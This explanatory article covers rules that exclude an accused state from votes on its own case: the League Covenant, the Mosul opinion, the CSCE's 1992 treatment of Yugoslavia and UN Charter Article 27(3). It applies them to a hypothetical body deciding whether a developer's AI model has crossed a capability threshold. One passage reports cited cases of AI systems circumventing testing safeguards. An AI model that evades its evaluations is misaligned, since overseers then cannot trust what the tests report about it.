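# Excluding the accused state from votes on its own AI developers' capabilities

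## What is a rule that excludes the accused state, and why would an AI agreement need one?

An exclusion rule stops a state from voting on, or blocking, an international decision about itself. Such rules go back at least to the League of Nations. In 1992 the members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe disregarded Yugoslavia's objection to a decision about Yugoslavia. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain Security Council votes.

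An agreement on artificial intelligence could run into the same difficulty. Suppose states agree to halt work on any AI model that crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, that triggers a duty such as a halt or an inspection. The threshold might be the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Some body then has to make a capability finding, which is a formal decision on whether a given model has crossed the threshold. The company that built the model has a home state, the country where it is based and whose law mainly governs it. That state has good reason to resist a finding that the model crossed the threshold, because it would lose revenue and perhaps a lead over its rivals in a halt. If the voting rules let it block the finding, the duty to halt never begins.

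The accused state is the one whose own conduct, or whose developer's model, is being voted on. "Accused" does not imply guilt. No international body had the power to make a capability finding in December 2026, so any vote on one is hypothetical for now.

### Consensus, majority voting and the veto

How easily the accused state could block a finding depends on how the body makes decisions. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no participating state formally objects. Governments like this method because it never binds them against their will, but it also lets the accused state, or any state friendly to it, block a finding alone.

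Under majority voting, a proposal passes if more than half the states, or some higher share such as two thirds, vote for it. The other states can outvote the accused state, so excluding it matters only when the vote is close. The larger worry is that a powerful state will refuse to join a body that can outvote it.

A veto is one member's power to defeat a proposal by voting against it, however many others vote in favour. The best-known vetoes belong to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States and China. If the Council as it now stands voted on a capability finding, the home state could therefore veto it in just the cases that people worry about most, unless the duty to abstain applied and the home state obeyed it.

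### Four forms of exclusion

The mildest rule lets the accused state attend, argue and vote, but disregards its objection. Under consensus minus one, for example, a decision passes if every other state goes along with it. Any of those states can still block the decision, so the accused state needs only one ally to protect it.

A duty to abstain leaves the accused state its seat and its right to speak but forbids it to vote. This prevents a veto, since a veto requires a negative vote. Its effect on a majority vote depends on how the rule defines the majority. Suppose the ten-member body decides by two thirds. If that means two thirds of all members, a proposal needs seven votes in favour whether the accused state votes no or abstains, so the duty to abstain makes no difference. If it means two thirds of the votes cast, only the other nine members vote and six votes are enough. The duty also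 works only if the accused state complies or a presiding officer is willing to refuse its vote.

States can go further and bar the accused state from taking part. It then leaves the room for that item and can neither speak nor vote on it. The other delegates can speak more freely in its absence. For AI, though, the body could lose important information, because the accused state may know more about the model than any other participant. Its law governs the developer, and its own agencies may have tested the system. A body could hear from the accused state before sending it out.

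The remaining device is a reverse vote, in which a measure goes ahead unless a stated majority, or all members, vote to stop it. If a panel of experts issues the capability finding and seven of the ten member states must vote to set it aside, the accused state keeps its vote but needs six others. If setting the finding aside takes all ten, a single state that wants it to stand can protect it. The advantage over the other devices is that nobody has to rule on which state is the accused. But a reverse vote also gives a great deal of power to whoever makes the first finding, so the dispute is likely to shift to the choice of experts.

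These devices differ from suspending a state's membership. Suspension temporarily removes a member's rights on all matters, usually as a penalty, and the other members have to decide to impose it. An exclusion rule removes the state's vote on one matter only and requires no prior finding of wrongdoing. A procedure for suspension or expulsion can also include an exclusion rule, because the members must settle whether a state may vote on its own case. Under Article 16(4) of the League's founding treaty, the Council could expel a member that had broken its obligations if all the other members on the Council agreed.

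### No one may judge their own cause

Excluding the accused state applies the old legal principle that no one may be judge in their own cause. Someone who stands to gain or lose by a ruling is a poor choice to make it. The English judge Edward Coke relied on this principle in *Dr Bonham's Case* in 1610, when he objected that London's College of Physicians could both fine an unlicensed doctor and keep part of the fine.

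The founders of the League of Nations, which began work in 1920, applied the principle to disputes between states. Under Article 5 of their treaty, the Covenant, decisions of the Council (a small body of great powers and elected members) and the Assembly (all members) generally needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting. Critics complained that this would paralyse the League. *The Future of the Covenant*, a pamphlet of the time, replies that in one important case, a dispute before the Council, the parties did not have to consent, and agreement among all the other members was enough.

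That exception was in Article 15. The Council first tried to settle a dispute by agreement. If it failed, it published a report with recommendations, which it could adopt by a bare majority. But the report carried legal weight only if every Council member other than the parties agreed to it, in which case all League members undertook not to go to war with any party that complied with the recommendations. If those Council members could not agree, each League member was again free to take whatever action it thought necessary.

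This gave the Council only limited power. Any third state on the Council could still prevent a unanimous report. A losing party did not have to carry out the recommendations, but it could not attack an opponent that complied with them. The Council could recommend nothing if it found that the dispute arose from a matter that international law left solely to one party's domestic jurisdiction. A home state would very probably claim that a model trained by a private company on its territory was such a matter. Article 15 also removed the votes of all parties to the dispute, including the complaining state's.

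In 1925 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era court at The Hague, had to decide how far the principle reached. The dispute was over Mosul, a province that Turkey claimed and that Britain wanted for Iraq, which Britain then administered under a League mandate. The 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, which made peace with Turkey, left this stretch of frontier open. It gave Britain and Turkey nine months to agree on a line and provided that the dispute would go to the League Council if they failed, which they did. Britain had a permanent seat on the Council, and Turkey, though not yet a League member, sat with the Council for this case. If the Council needed unanimity and both their votes counted, either country could block any frontier it disliked.

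The correspondence in the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 12* gives the wording of two questions that the Council of the League of Nations referred to the Court on 19 September 1925. The first was whether the Council's decision was to be an arbitral award, a recommendation or simple mediation. The second was whether the decision had to be unanimous and whether the interested parties could vote on it. The Court's registrar also asked the League for a list of the Council's earlier decisions, marked to show whether the parties had voted. The League's secretariat promised to do what it could, but warned that it did not mean to suggest any analogy between those cases and this one.

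The Court answered on 21 November 1925, in *Interpretation of the Treaty of Lausanne, Article 3, paragraph 2*. It held that the Council's decision would bind both Britain and Turkey, because they had meant to obtain a final frontier. It also held that the Council's ordinary rule of unanimity applied, even though the Covenant had not given the Council this task. By itself, that rule would have given each party a veto.

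The Court avoided this result by relying on Articles 15 and 16(4), under which the Council could reach unanimity without the vote of the state concerned. It read those clauses as applications of the general principle that no one can judge their own case, and it applied the same principle to the Mosul decision. It also reasoned that if both parties had to accept the frontier, either could block any decision, and sending the dispute to the Council would have been pointless. So Britain and Turkey could vote, but the Council would not count their votes when determining whether it was unanimous.

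In December 1925 the Council awarded nearly all of the province to Iraq. The exclusion rule had produced a decision, but Turkey at first rejected it and accepted the frontier only in June 1926, in a separate treaty with Britain and Iraq that gave Turkey a share of Iraqi oil revenue for 25 years.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* criticizes the Court's reasoning. It argues that the principle has no place in political disputes, because nearly every political measure affects some of the states that vote on it, and their votes could then never count. It also finds a tension within the opinion. The Court had remarked that it was "hardly conceivable" for the Council to adopt resolutions on world peace against the will of those members who would bear the larger share of the consequences, yet Britain and Turkey were going to bear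 most of the consequences of the Mosul frontier. According to the same article, Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the period, called the opinion a "bold piece of judicial legislation" but praised the Court's determination to see the purpose of the Covenant fulfilled.

The objection carries over to AI, since the home state would bear much of the burden of a halt, but it seems stronger against some votes than others. Whether a model can do a certain thing is a question of fact, to be answered by a standard the home state accepted beforehand, so the comparison with a judge holds up fairly well. How long a halt should last, or what should happen to the model afterwards, is a political choice, and the case for excluding the state that must carry it out is much weaker. If a finding automatically triggered a halt, the agreement would combine the two decisions, and the home state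 would treat a vote about the facts as a vote about its industry.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments have begun to ask for an institution that would need some answer to this problem. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a joint statement on frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the site of the Office of the President of Finland, asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states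 when capability thresholds are crossed".

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. They were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders, two of them from Finland, representing 20 countries. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By 22 October, the list had grown to 30 countries and the Commission, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, 'Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü' toplantısına katıldı* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting on 28 October, according to *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul, and experts from interested states were to discuss possible international mechanisms afterwards.

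China and the United States, the two states most likely to be the accused, did not sign at the launch, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, adds Britain, France, Japan and India to the list of absent states. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, did back the idea of an institution, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. In November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

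The Call is a political statement that leaves nearly all of the design open. It is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also contains no voting rule. To "convene" is only to hold a meeting, which is much less than ordering a halt. But if the meeting is to begin "when capability thresholds are crossed", someone must first determine that a developer's model has crossed one, and the signatories did not say who. If that decision needed consensus among the members, the home state could block the meeting as easily as it could block a halt.

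Agreeing on a test might not remove the need for a vote. The signatories cite recent cases of AI systems circumventing testing safeguards, and a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe if the model can get round the test. People would still have to judge whether the test measured the right thing and whether the developer had given the evaluators enough access.

A proposal from within the group could work against an exclusion rule. Sabah reported that at the October meeting Hakan Fidan, Türkiye's foreign minister, called for an approach that all countries could accept, in which they would recognise one another's safety evaluations. Depending on the details, other countries might then have to accept the home state's own evaluation of its company's model, which would avoid a confrontation but let the accused state judge its own case.

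States would have to agree on any exclusion rule before a dispute arose over a particular model. Britain and Turkey agreed to refer their frontier dispute to the Council two years before the Court told them that their votes would not count. Without that agreement, the Council could not have made a binding decision. If a state has not joined an AI agreement, the members' finding does not bind it, so it loses nothing when they disregard its objection.

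## How was Yugoslavia kept from blocking the CSCE in 1992?

Yugoslavia lost its power to block a decision in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) under an arrangement it had accepted only three and a half months earlier. Britain and Turkey had also accepted in advance the arrangement that took away their power to block a decision in the Mosul dispute. The CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995.

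The CSCE began in the 1970s as a series of meetings between the two Cold War blocs and the European countries that belonged to neither. In 1975 its members signed the Helsinki Final Act, a set of politically but not legally binding principles on frontiers, the use of force and human rights. Yugoslavia was a founder, and Belgrade hosted the first follow-up conference in 1977 and 1978.

The CSCE worked by consensus because neither bloc would have joined a body in which the other might outvote it. Consensus also made sense because no court could enforce the members' commitments, and a government was unlikely to keep one it had never agreed to. In 1990 the members set up a Council of foreign ministers and a Committee of Senior Officials to act between the ministers' meetings, and both also worked by consensus.

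When war broke out inside Yugoslavia in 1991, the consensus rule let the Yugoslav delegation block any CSCE response. According to Augustín (2023), in *The Helsinki Process during the CSCE Chairmanship*, the delegation spent a long time blocking texts that might have led to progress. This claim appears to rest on his interview with Pavol Hamžík, a former member of the Czechoslovak delegation, which supported changing the rule. It is therefore one side's recollection thirty years later, but it is consistent with what the ministers did next.

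### What paragraph 16 allowed

The foreign ministers met in Prague on 30 and 31 January 1992 and adopted the Prague Document, which appears in the CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992). Paragraph 16 contains the exclusion rule that diplomats came to call consensus minus one, and the rule took effect at once.

The rule applies only to "clear, gross and uncorrected violations of relevant CSCE commitments". The document defines none of these words. On their ordinary meaning, the breach must be evident and serious, and the state must have failed to put it right. The document also doesn't specify which commitments are "relevant". The paragraph's stated purpose is to safeguard human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which clearly covers the expulsion of civilians. It less obviously covers an attack on a neighbouring state, though that became the main charge against Yugoslavia.

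Under the rule, either the Council or the Committee of Senior Officials "may" act, so nobody had a duty to respond, however bad the violation. Including the officials made the rule much quicker to use, because they were to meet at least every three months, whereas the Council's ministers might meet only once a year. The officials took the decisions against Yugoslavia in May and July 1992.

They may act "if necessary in the absence of the consent of the State concerned". The words "if necessary" suggest that the others should seek that state's agreement first. "State" is singular, so they can disregard only one state's objection, whereas Article 15 of the League Covenant removed the votes of both sides. Bosnia and Herzegovina joined the CSCE on 30 April 1992, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, so it had a full say in decisions about the war on its territory.

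Finally, paragraph 16 lets the other states issue declarations or take other political steps only if these apply "outside the territory of the State concerned". They could condemn Yugoslavia or shut it out of a meeting in Helsinki, but they could not use the paragraph to send observers or troops into the country against its will. An AI agreement with the same limit would let the other states publish a finding against the home state's developer, but not inspect a data centre there or halt a training run.

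A broader rule would probably have failed. Hamžík told Augustín that in talks on peacekeeping later that spring, Russia and other former Soviet republics worried about interference in states' internal affairs. Even the narrow rule needed consensus, so Yugoslavia could have vetoed paragraph 16 in January, but it did not. Perhaps it thought a general rule that named no country, and allowed little more than declarations, was not worth fighting. It almost certainly knew the rule could be used against it, since at the same meeting the ministers discussed the Yugoslav war at length and considered a report on human rights in the country.

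### From the May declaration to the empty chair

By May 1992 the war had spread to Bosnia, and "Yugoslavia" meant only Serbia and Montenegro, which had formed a new federal republic in April and claimed the old state's seat. At an emergency meeting in Helsinki on 12 May, the CSCE's senior officials condemned those responsible for the fighting in Bosnia and criticised Belgrade for doing too little to end it. They also decided that until 30 June they would act on matters relating to the crisis without Yugoslavia's consent, citing "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" (Perry 1998, *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*).

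Yugoslavia lost only the power to block decisions about the war, and only for seven weeks. It kept its seat and its say on other subjects, though Perry calls this an initial suspension. The Yugoslav foreign ministry described the decision as a compromise in a statement that Djoric (1992) passed to the UN secretary-general in *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*. The ministry described days of hard bargaining over whether Yugoslavia should remain in the CSCE, and it thanked the states that had argued against shutting it out.

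Those states soon gave in. On 8 July, the day before a summit of CSCE leaders in Helsinki, the senior officials suspended Yugoslavia altogether, again by consensus minus one. Valls, in *Admission to and suspension from the CSCE/OSCE*, describes the grounds as Yugoslavia's attacks on Bosnia's independence and territory through the Serbian-controlled army. The suspension covered the summit and all later meetings until 13 October. The leaders confirmed it on 10 July, which is probably why Perry gives that as the date of the suspension.

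This measure was much more severe than the one in May. Yugoslavia's delegates could no longer attend any meeting or join any debate, even on subjects that had nothing to do with Bosnia. They could still receive documents and circulate their own. The other states also expected Yugoslavia to honour its CSCE commitments and keep paying its share of the budget, though it stopped paying after 1994. So the members suspended Yugoslavia under a rule that excluded the accused state from the decision, much as Article 16(4) of the League Covenant had combined such a rule with expulsion.

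The senior officials maintained the suspension in September, November and December 1992 and again in August 1993. Perry lists no later renewals, but the suspension stayed in force without a formal debate. Imposing it had required the agreement of every state except Yugoslavia, but readmission required full consensus, so by 1998 any participating state could block Yugoslavia's return. Simic, in *The OSCE and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, reported a belief in Belgrade that Albania and the other former Yugoslav republics would probably have an interest in doing so.

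The deadlock ended after President Slobodan Milošević fell from power in October 2000. His successor, Vojislav Koštunica, applied to join on 6 November. RFE/RL reported that one of the OSCE's conditions was that the country apply as one of several successors to the old Yugoslavia, which meant giving up its claim to be the same state. The Permanent Council, by then the OSCE's regular decision-making body, accepted the application on 10 November in *Decision No. 380* (2000). Albania joined the consensus and had its reasons attached to the record. One OSCE web page dates the return to 7 November, but the decision and the journal of the meeting are both dated 10 November.

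### One use or several?

The 1992 suspension is the only time members have used consensus minus one, according to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*. Karádi's *Change of Government in Belgrade*, written shortly after the readmission, also calls it the only use up to then. But on 12 May, eight weeks before the suspension, the Yugoslav foreign ministry was already complaining that the other members had applied the rule. It said that it could not accept the declaration and that, because of paragraph 16, it could not prevent its adoption.

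The ministry was right about the May decision. The officials repeated the paragraph's test and expressly acted without Yugoslavia's consent, and Augustín, who worked in the OSCE's archives, also dates the first use to 12 May. Simic adds a further declaration on 20 May. There were at least three uses in 1992 if a use means a decision that the other states took without the accused state's consent. The OSCE's count makes sense if a use means a whole case against one state, or a suspension. The renewals hardly belong in either count, because Yugoslavia was no longer present to object.

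Simic says that the CSCE also used consensus minus one to admit Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia. This is doubtful, because paragraph 16 covers responses to violations, not the admission of new states. Yugoslavia may simply not have objected, since it said in a letter circulated by the United Nations in 1992 that it would not obstruct the breakaway republics' entry into international institutions. Simic also dates the admission of Slovenia and Croatia to February, but the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe dates it to 24 March.

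### Did the exception destroy the rule?

Yugoslavia's main complaint was that abandoning consensus would change the nature of the CSCE. The foreign ministry argued that consensus was one of the organisation's "basic postulates", and that applying it without exception set the CSCE apart from other institutions. Without it, a place for dialogue would become a place for "accusations and punishment". In the ministry's view, states had made their promises believing that nobody could use the CSCE's procedures against them.

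Yugoslavia was in a weak position to say so. The ministers had created the exception by consensus in January, when Yugoslavia's delegation could have stopped them. The government in Belgrade insisted that it represented the same state, so it could hardly claim the old seat while rejecting what that state had accepted. Perry also defends the exception on the practical ground that the CSCE's founders had mainly been thinking of conflicts between states. By 1992 conflicts within states were the greater danger, and a government accused of abuses at home could use consensus to stop the other states from acting.

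The complaint has more force against the suspension. Simic points out that no CSCE document had provided for suspending a member, and reports that some European diplomats and security experts agreed with Belgrade that the step lacked a proper basis. A defender could answer that keeping a delegation out of a conference hall in Helsinki is a political step outside Yugoslavia's territory, which is all that paragraph 16 requires. That is a fair reading, but a state that agrees to have its objection disregarded on one matter has not obviously agreed to be excluded from decisions on all of them. A government deciding whether to join an AI agreement would want the text to specify whether members can be suspended.

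The complaint was wrong as a prediction. The CSCE kept consensus for its ordinary business and continued to admit new members, and Yugoslavia itself wanted to come back.

### Why no other state objected

Russia, Yugoslavia's most important traditional ally, could have stopped any of the 1992 decisions by objecting in its place. It let those decisions and their renewals pass, although Perry reports that it generally favoured bringing Yugoslavia back. Russia did use its power to block at the CSCE's Budapest summit in December 1994. The Moscow Times' *Russia prevents summit accord* also describes a fresh Russian appeal that week to consider easing the UN's sanctions on Yugoslavia. If Russia had objected on Yugoslavia's behalf in July 1992, paragraph 16 would have been useless. After 2022, when Russia was the accused state, it could look to Belarus to object on its behalf.

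Governments were abandoning Yugoslavia that spring, so defending it in the CSCE was politically risky. The European Community had agreed on diplomatic sanctions on 11 May, the day before the first declaration. A European Commission paper on those measures put the name "Yugoslavia" in quotation marks and treated the country's place in international organisations as unresolved. According to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Munich Economic Summit* (1992), the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies condemned the violence on 7 July and singled out the Serbian leadership and the army it controlled. Unlike the United States or China, Yugoslavia was friendless, and many governments did not accept that the seat was rightfully its own.

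The facts were also hard to dispute. Human rights rapporteurs sent by the CSCE (1992) toured most of the former Yugoslavia in early May and reported that the situation had deteriorated dramatically and that "ethnic cleansing", the forcible removal of people because of their ethnic origin, seemed to be the worst danger. On 15 May, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 752 (1992)* (1992) described a "rapid and violent deterioration" in Bosnia. Governments could argue about how to divide the blame, but none needed a technical test to know that something terrible was happening. Evidence about an AI model would rarely be so clear, and a model can cross a capability threshold even if its home state has violated nothing.

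Finally, the suspension required very little of the states that had to agree to it. They lost no money or trade and put none of their soldiers at risk. Yugoslavia lost its seat in a body whose decisions had no legal force. The Russian government would have objected to sending troops, but it could accept leaving that seat empty.

The absence of any objection was essential, because the rule requires it. The other conditions help to explain that absence, but we cannot tell from one case which of them were essential. They may also depend on one another. If the penalty had been heavier, Yugoslavia might have found a defender despite the evidence.

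### What the exclusion achieved

As its drafters intended, the rule let the CSCE condemn the war in Bosnia and decide how to respond without Yugoslavia's consent.

The suspension did not stop the war. In December 1992, five months after the suspension, NATO (1992) declared itself "profoundly disturbed by the deteriorating situation". The fighting in Bosnia continued until 1995, and a new war began in Kosovo in 1998. Perry, writing that year, concluded that the suspension had "achieved little", except perhaps to give the OSCE the moral high ground. She thought the members' statements on Kosovo reached only those who already agreed, since the one government able to change the situation was absent.

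Perry's verdict is fair, though nobody should have expected much more of so light a measure. Other institutions were applying far heavier pressure. On the day the summit confirmed the suspension, ministers of the Western European Union, a defence alliance, also met in Helsinki and agreed to send ships and aircraft to monitor the UN embargo (WEU 1992). If Belgrade had changed course that autumn, nobody could have credited the suspension. Yugoslavia's readmission in 2000 does not prove that the suspension worked either. Milošević fell because he lost an election, tried to hold on and faced mass protests. Yugoslavia regained its OSCE seat because the government had changed, and Karádi's account gives no sign that the seat helped to cause that change.

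The suspension also led to the CSCE losing its mission in Yugoslavia. In 1992 the CSCE had placed a long-term mission in Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina, three parts of Serbia with large minorities. The mission needed Belgrade's consent because paragraph 16 did not cover action inside the country. Belgrade signed an agreement on the mission's work in October 1992, after the suspension, but later refused to extend it unless Yugoslavia got its seat back. The other states rejected this condition, and the mandate expired on 28 June 1993. Karádi writes that the organisation was for practical purposes absent from Yugoslavia for the next five years, and he judges that it had deprived itself of what little influence it had. It returned in October 1998, when Milošević, under threat of NATO air raids, agreed to accept 2,000 unarmed observers in Kosovo.

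In talks during the summer of 1998, the OSCE wanted its mission back in Yugoslavia before it would consider lifting the suspension, while Yugoslavia wanted the suspension lifted before it would let the mission in. Yugoslavia later offered to do both at once, but the OSCE said that was not enough.

Perry proposed letting Yugoslavia apply as a new member and, if the other states accepted it, using consensus minus one only when Yugoslavia obstructed decisions about its own region. That would have been close to the arrangement of 12 May 1992. A body that makes findings about AI capabilities would depend on the home state for access to the developer, much as the CSCE depended on Belgrade for access to Kosovo. The body would therefore have good reason to disregard the home state's objection to the finding but leave that state's other membership rights intact.

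## What does Article 27(3) of the UN Charter require, and how often has it been obeyed?

The CSCE's rule let the other members disregard Yugoslavia's objection whether or not Yugoslavia cooperated. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter depends much more on the accused state's cooperation, because it requires that state to abstain. Six members of the Security Council abstained between 1946 and 1960. Since then, members have nearly always voted on their own disputes, and permanent members have vetoed resolutions about their own conduct. The duty is still in the Charter, and most lawyers who have studied it recently think it is still binding.

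### What the clause covers

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 27(3), a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. The same sentence limits the veto by providing that "in decisions under Chapter VI, and under paragraph 3 of Article 52 ...".

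*In Hindsight*, a short history by the research organisation Security Council Report, lists four conditions that must all hold before a Council member has to abstain.

The duty to abstain applies only to decisions that are not procedural. The Council treats the order of its agenda, the adjournment of a meeting and an invitation to a non-member to speak as procedural. These decisions need nine votes and cannot be vetoed, and a party to the dispute may vote on them.

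The decision must also fall under Chapter VI or Article 52(3). Chapter VI covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and allows the Council to investigate a dispute and recommend terms but not to impose them. Article 52(3) is a minor addition about local disputes that the Council encourages regional organisations to settle. The duty to abstain does not apply to Chapter VII, which covers threats to the peace and acts of aggression and allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force. A permanent member accused of attacking its neighbour may therefore have to sit out a vote that recommends talks, but it can veto sanctions against itself.

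The duty to abstain applies only when a Council member is a party to a dispute. The Charter defines neither "party" nor "dispute". It also uses a looser term, "situation", for circumstances that might lead to friction between states, but the abstention clause does not mention situations. Council members have argued about whether a state becomes a party by giving another state substantial diplomatic, political and military support, or by having an "intimate connection" with the issue.

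If a government complained to the Council about an American or Chinese AI model, the duty to abstain might apply to a vote on whether to investigate, but not to a vote under Chapter VII on ordering the developer to halt. If no government had complained, the developer's home state could say that there was no dispute.

The duty to abstain applies to all fifteen members, but it matters far more for the permanent five because abstaining means giving up their veto. An elected member loses influence over the result only if it wanted to vote yes. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, note that governments widely accepted from the outset that an obligatory abstention would not defeat a proposal, even though Article 27(3) calls for the concurring votes of the permanent members.

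Permanent members can also abstain by choice. The Soviet Union did so in April 1946 on a draft resolution about Spain, explaining that a vote against would have blocked it, and the Council treated the draft as adopted. Dozens of other voluntary abstentions followed. So a permanent member's abstention is evidence that it obeyed the clause only if something else, such as its own explanation, links the abstention to the clause.

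### The compromise at Yalta

The leaders of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Security Council's voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. The Americans and British held that no state should judge its own cause, so they wanted a member to abstain on any dispute to which it was a party, even if the Council was considering enforcement. The Soviet Union opposed anything that would weaken the veto. Under the compromise, a party had to abstain while the Council was trying to settle a dispute peacefully but could vote once the Council turned to enforcement.

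That June, at the San Francisco conference that drew up the Charter, the three powers and China defended the formula by comparing it with the League of Nations. Article 15 of the League Covenant had excluded the parties' votes, but the four governments pointed out that most disputes had come to the League under Article 11. There the League Council always counted the parties' votes toward unanimity, so either side could block even an investigation. Peters (2023), in *The war in Ukraine and legal limitations on Russian vetoes*, uses this statement to argue that the drafters meant to keep directly involved states from voting. The statement is good evidence that they wanted to stop a party from blocking an inquiry, but weaker evidence of how broadly they understood the word "party".

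Smaller states at San Francisco still objected to any veto over peaceful settlement. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recalls that Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them that if they defeated the veto they would have torn up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy of the draft. The four governments argued that permanent members could not be expected to take on a duty to act because of a decision they had not agreed to. This argument is serious when the decision may send a country's soldiers to war, but much weaker when the Council only wants to recommend talks, which helps explain why the great powers could accept a limit on the veto in peaceful settlement.

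### Who abstained between 1946 and 1960

The Council had to consider the clause almost as soon as it began work. *Article 27*, a chapter in the United Nations' official record of how it has applied the Charter, describes two cases from February 1946 in which members avoided a ruling.

The Soviet Union had complained about British troops in Greece. Before a vote on a Polish proposal, the Netherlands asked whether the parties to the dispute could take part. The Australian president of the Council replied that the clause would apply once the Council had declared the matter a dispute. It had made no such declaration, so every member voted, and the proposal failed. The Soviet Union then announced that it would vote against an Egyptian proposal that described the troops as no threat to peace. Other members argued that the proposal fell under Chapter VI, so neither Britain nor the Soviet Union could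 vote on it. The Council avoided the problem by accepting its president's summary of the discussion without a vote.

Ten days later the Council dealt with a complaint by Syria and Lebanon, which wanted British and French troops to leave. The president offered to rule that a dispute existed if nobody objected. Britain and France objected but said they would abstain anyway, and France spoke of wanting "to set the example of not participating". The Council accepted their offer to abstain and expressly left the legal question open. Britain and France were the first states to act as the clause requires, although they had not admitted that it applied to them.

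Security Council Report identifies six members that acknowledged the duty to abstain, openly or by implication, when they held back their votes. The table counts each vote separately, including votes on amendments.

| Year | Member | Subject | Votes held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | France and the United Kingdom | Their troops in Lebanon and Syria | 3 each | Abstained without accepting that a dispute existed |
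| 1947 | United Kingdom | Corfu Channel, a dispute with Albania | 2 | Acknowledged the duty by implication |
| 1947 | United Kingdom | Egypt's complaint against Britain | 11 | Acknowledged the duty by implication |
| 1950 | Egypt | Palestine | 1 | Cited Article 27(3) |
| 1950–51 | India | Its dispute with Pakistan | 6 | Cited Article 27(3) |
| 1952 | Pakistan | Its dispute with India | 1 | Acknowledged the duty by implication |
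| 1960 | Argentina | The abduction of Adolf Eichmann | 1 | Cited Article 27(3) |

This comes to 28 withheld votes. Britain withheld 16 of them, 11 over a single complaint. Security Council Report, drawing on work by the international lawyer Enrico Milano, counts cases instead and finds eight of compliance between 1946 and 1951: four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. Britain and France are the only permanent members in either count, with the Soviet Union, China and the United States absent from both.

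India and Pakistan are the best example of consistent obedience. India sat on the Council in 1950 and 1951, and Pakistan in 1952 and 1953. Each abstained from every vote on their dispute during its term, though Pakistan joined in one decision that the Council took without a vote. Each had reason to want the other to do the same. But neither had a veto, so they gave up much less by abstaining than a permanent member would have.

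After Israeli agents seized Eichmann, a fugitive Nazi official, in Argentina and took him to Israel, Argentina drafted a resolution declaring that such acts affected a state's sovereignty. Its delegate referred to Article 27(3) and said that Argentina would not take part in the vote, but declined to analyse how the clause applied. According to the United Nations' *Article 27* for 1959 to 1966, eight members voted for the resolution and none against. The Council then had eleven members and a resolution needed only seven votes, so Argentina's vote was not needed.

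The duty already had limits in these early years. In February 1947 the Council was preparing to appoint a sub-committee to examine the evidence in the Corfu Channel case, in which Britain blamed Albania for mines that had damaged two British warships. Britain asked whether it could vote. The Belgian president replied that the decision did not fall under Chapter VI, and Britain voted. Another permanent member thought this was a decision to investigate and therefore a matter of substance, but did not press the point. Lawyers today generally agree with that member. On a similar vote about evidence concerning an AI model, the home state would probably have to abstain if it was a party to a dispute.

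In 1948 the four powers occupying Berlin, all permanent members, voted on a draft resolution about their own quarrel over the city. In 1951 the Council considered Israel's complaint that Egypt was restricting shipping through the Suez Canal. Egypt, no longer a Council member, argued that Britain, France, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States should abstain because they had sent it similar complaints. The five answered that the parties before the Council were Egypt and Israel, and that a political body would always include states with some interest in a dispute. If all five had abstained, only six members could have voted, one fewer than the Council needed for a decision. Egypt proposed putting the question to the International Court of Justice, but no Council member sponsored the request. On 1 September all five voted for the resolution on Israel's complaint.

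The five had a reasonable argument, but they had made the same complaint themselves, and a narrow definition of "party" let them help decide whether that complaint was justified.

The Council did not compel any of the abstentions in the table. The United Nations notes that from 1947 members abstained in line with the clause without the Council indicating that they had to. As a result, little held members to the duty once they stopped abstaining regularly.

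### How the duty fell out of use

Security Council Report cites Milano's finding of 16 cases between 1952 and 1990 in which a member failed to abstain. That figure depends on his judgement of which matters were disputes under Chapter VI. On at least ten occasions before 1991, someone at a Council meeting asked whether a member should abstain, but without success.

France faced such a challenge in February 1976, after it vetoed a draft resolution opposing a referendum it planned to hold on the island of Mayotte. The Comoros, which had declared independence from France the year before, claimed the island. Several elected members argued that the draft aimed at the peaceful settlement of a dispute and that France, as a party, had no right to vote. The French delegate replied that for years the Council had let states vote on situations of this kind even when directly concerned, just as they could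 under Chapter VII. The president explained that the challenge had come too late in any case, because members must question another state's right to vote before the vote takes place.

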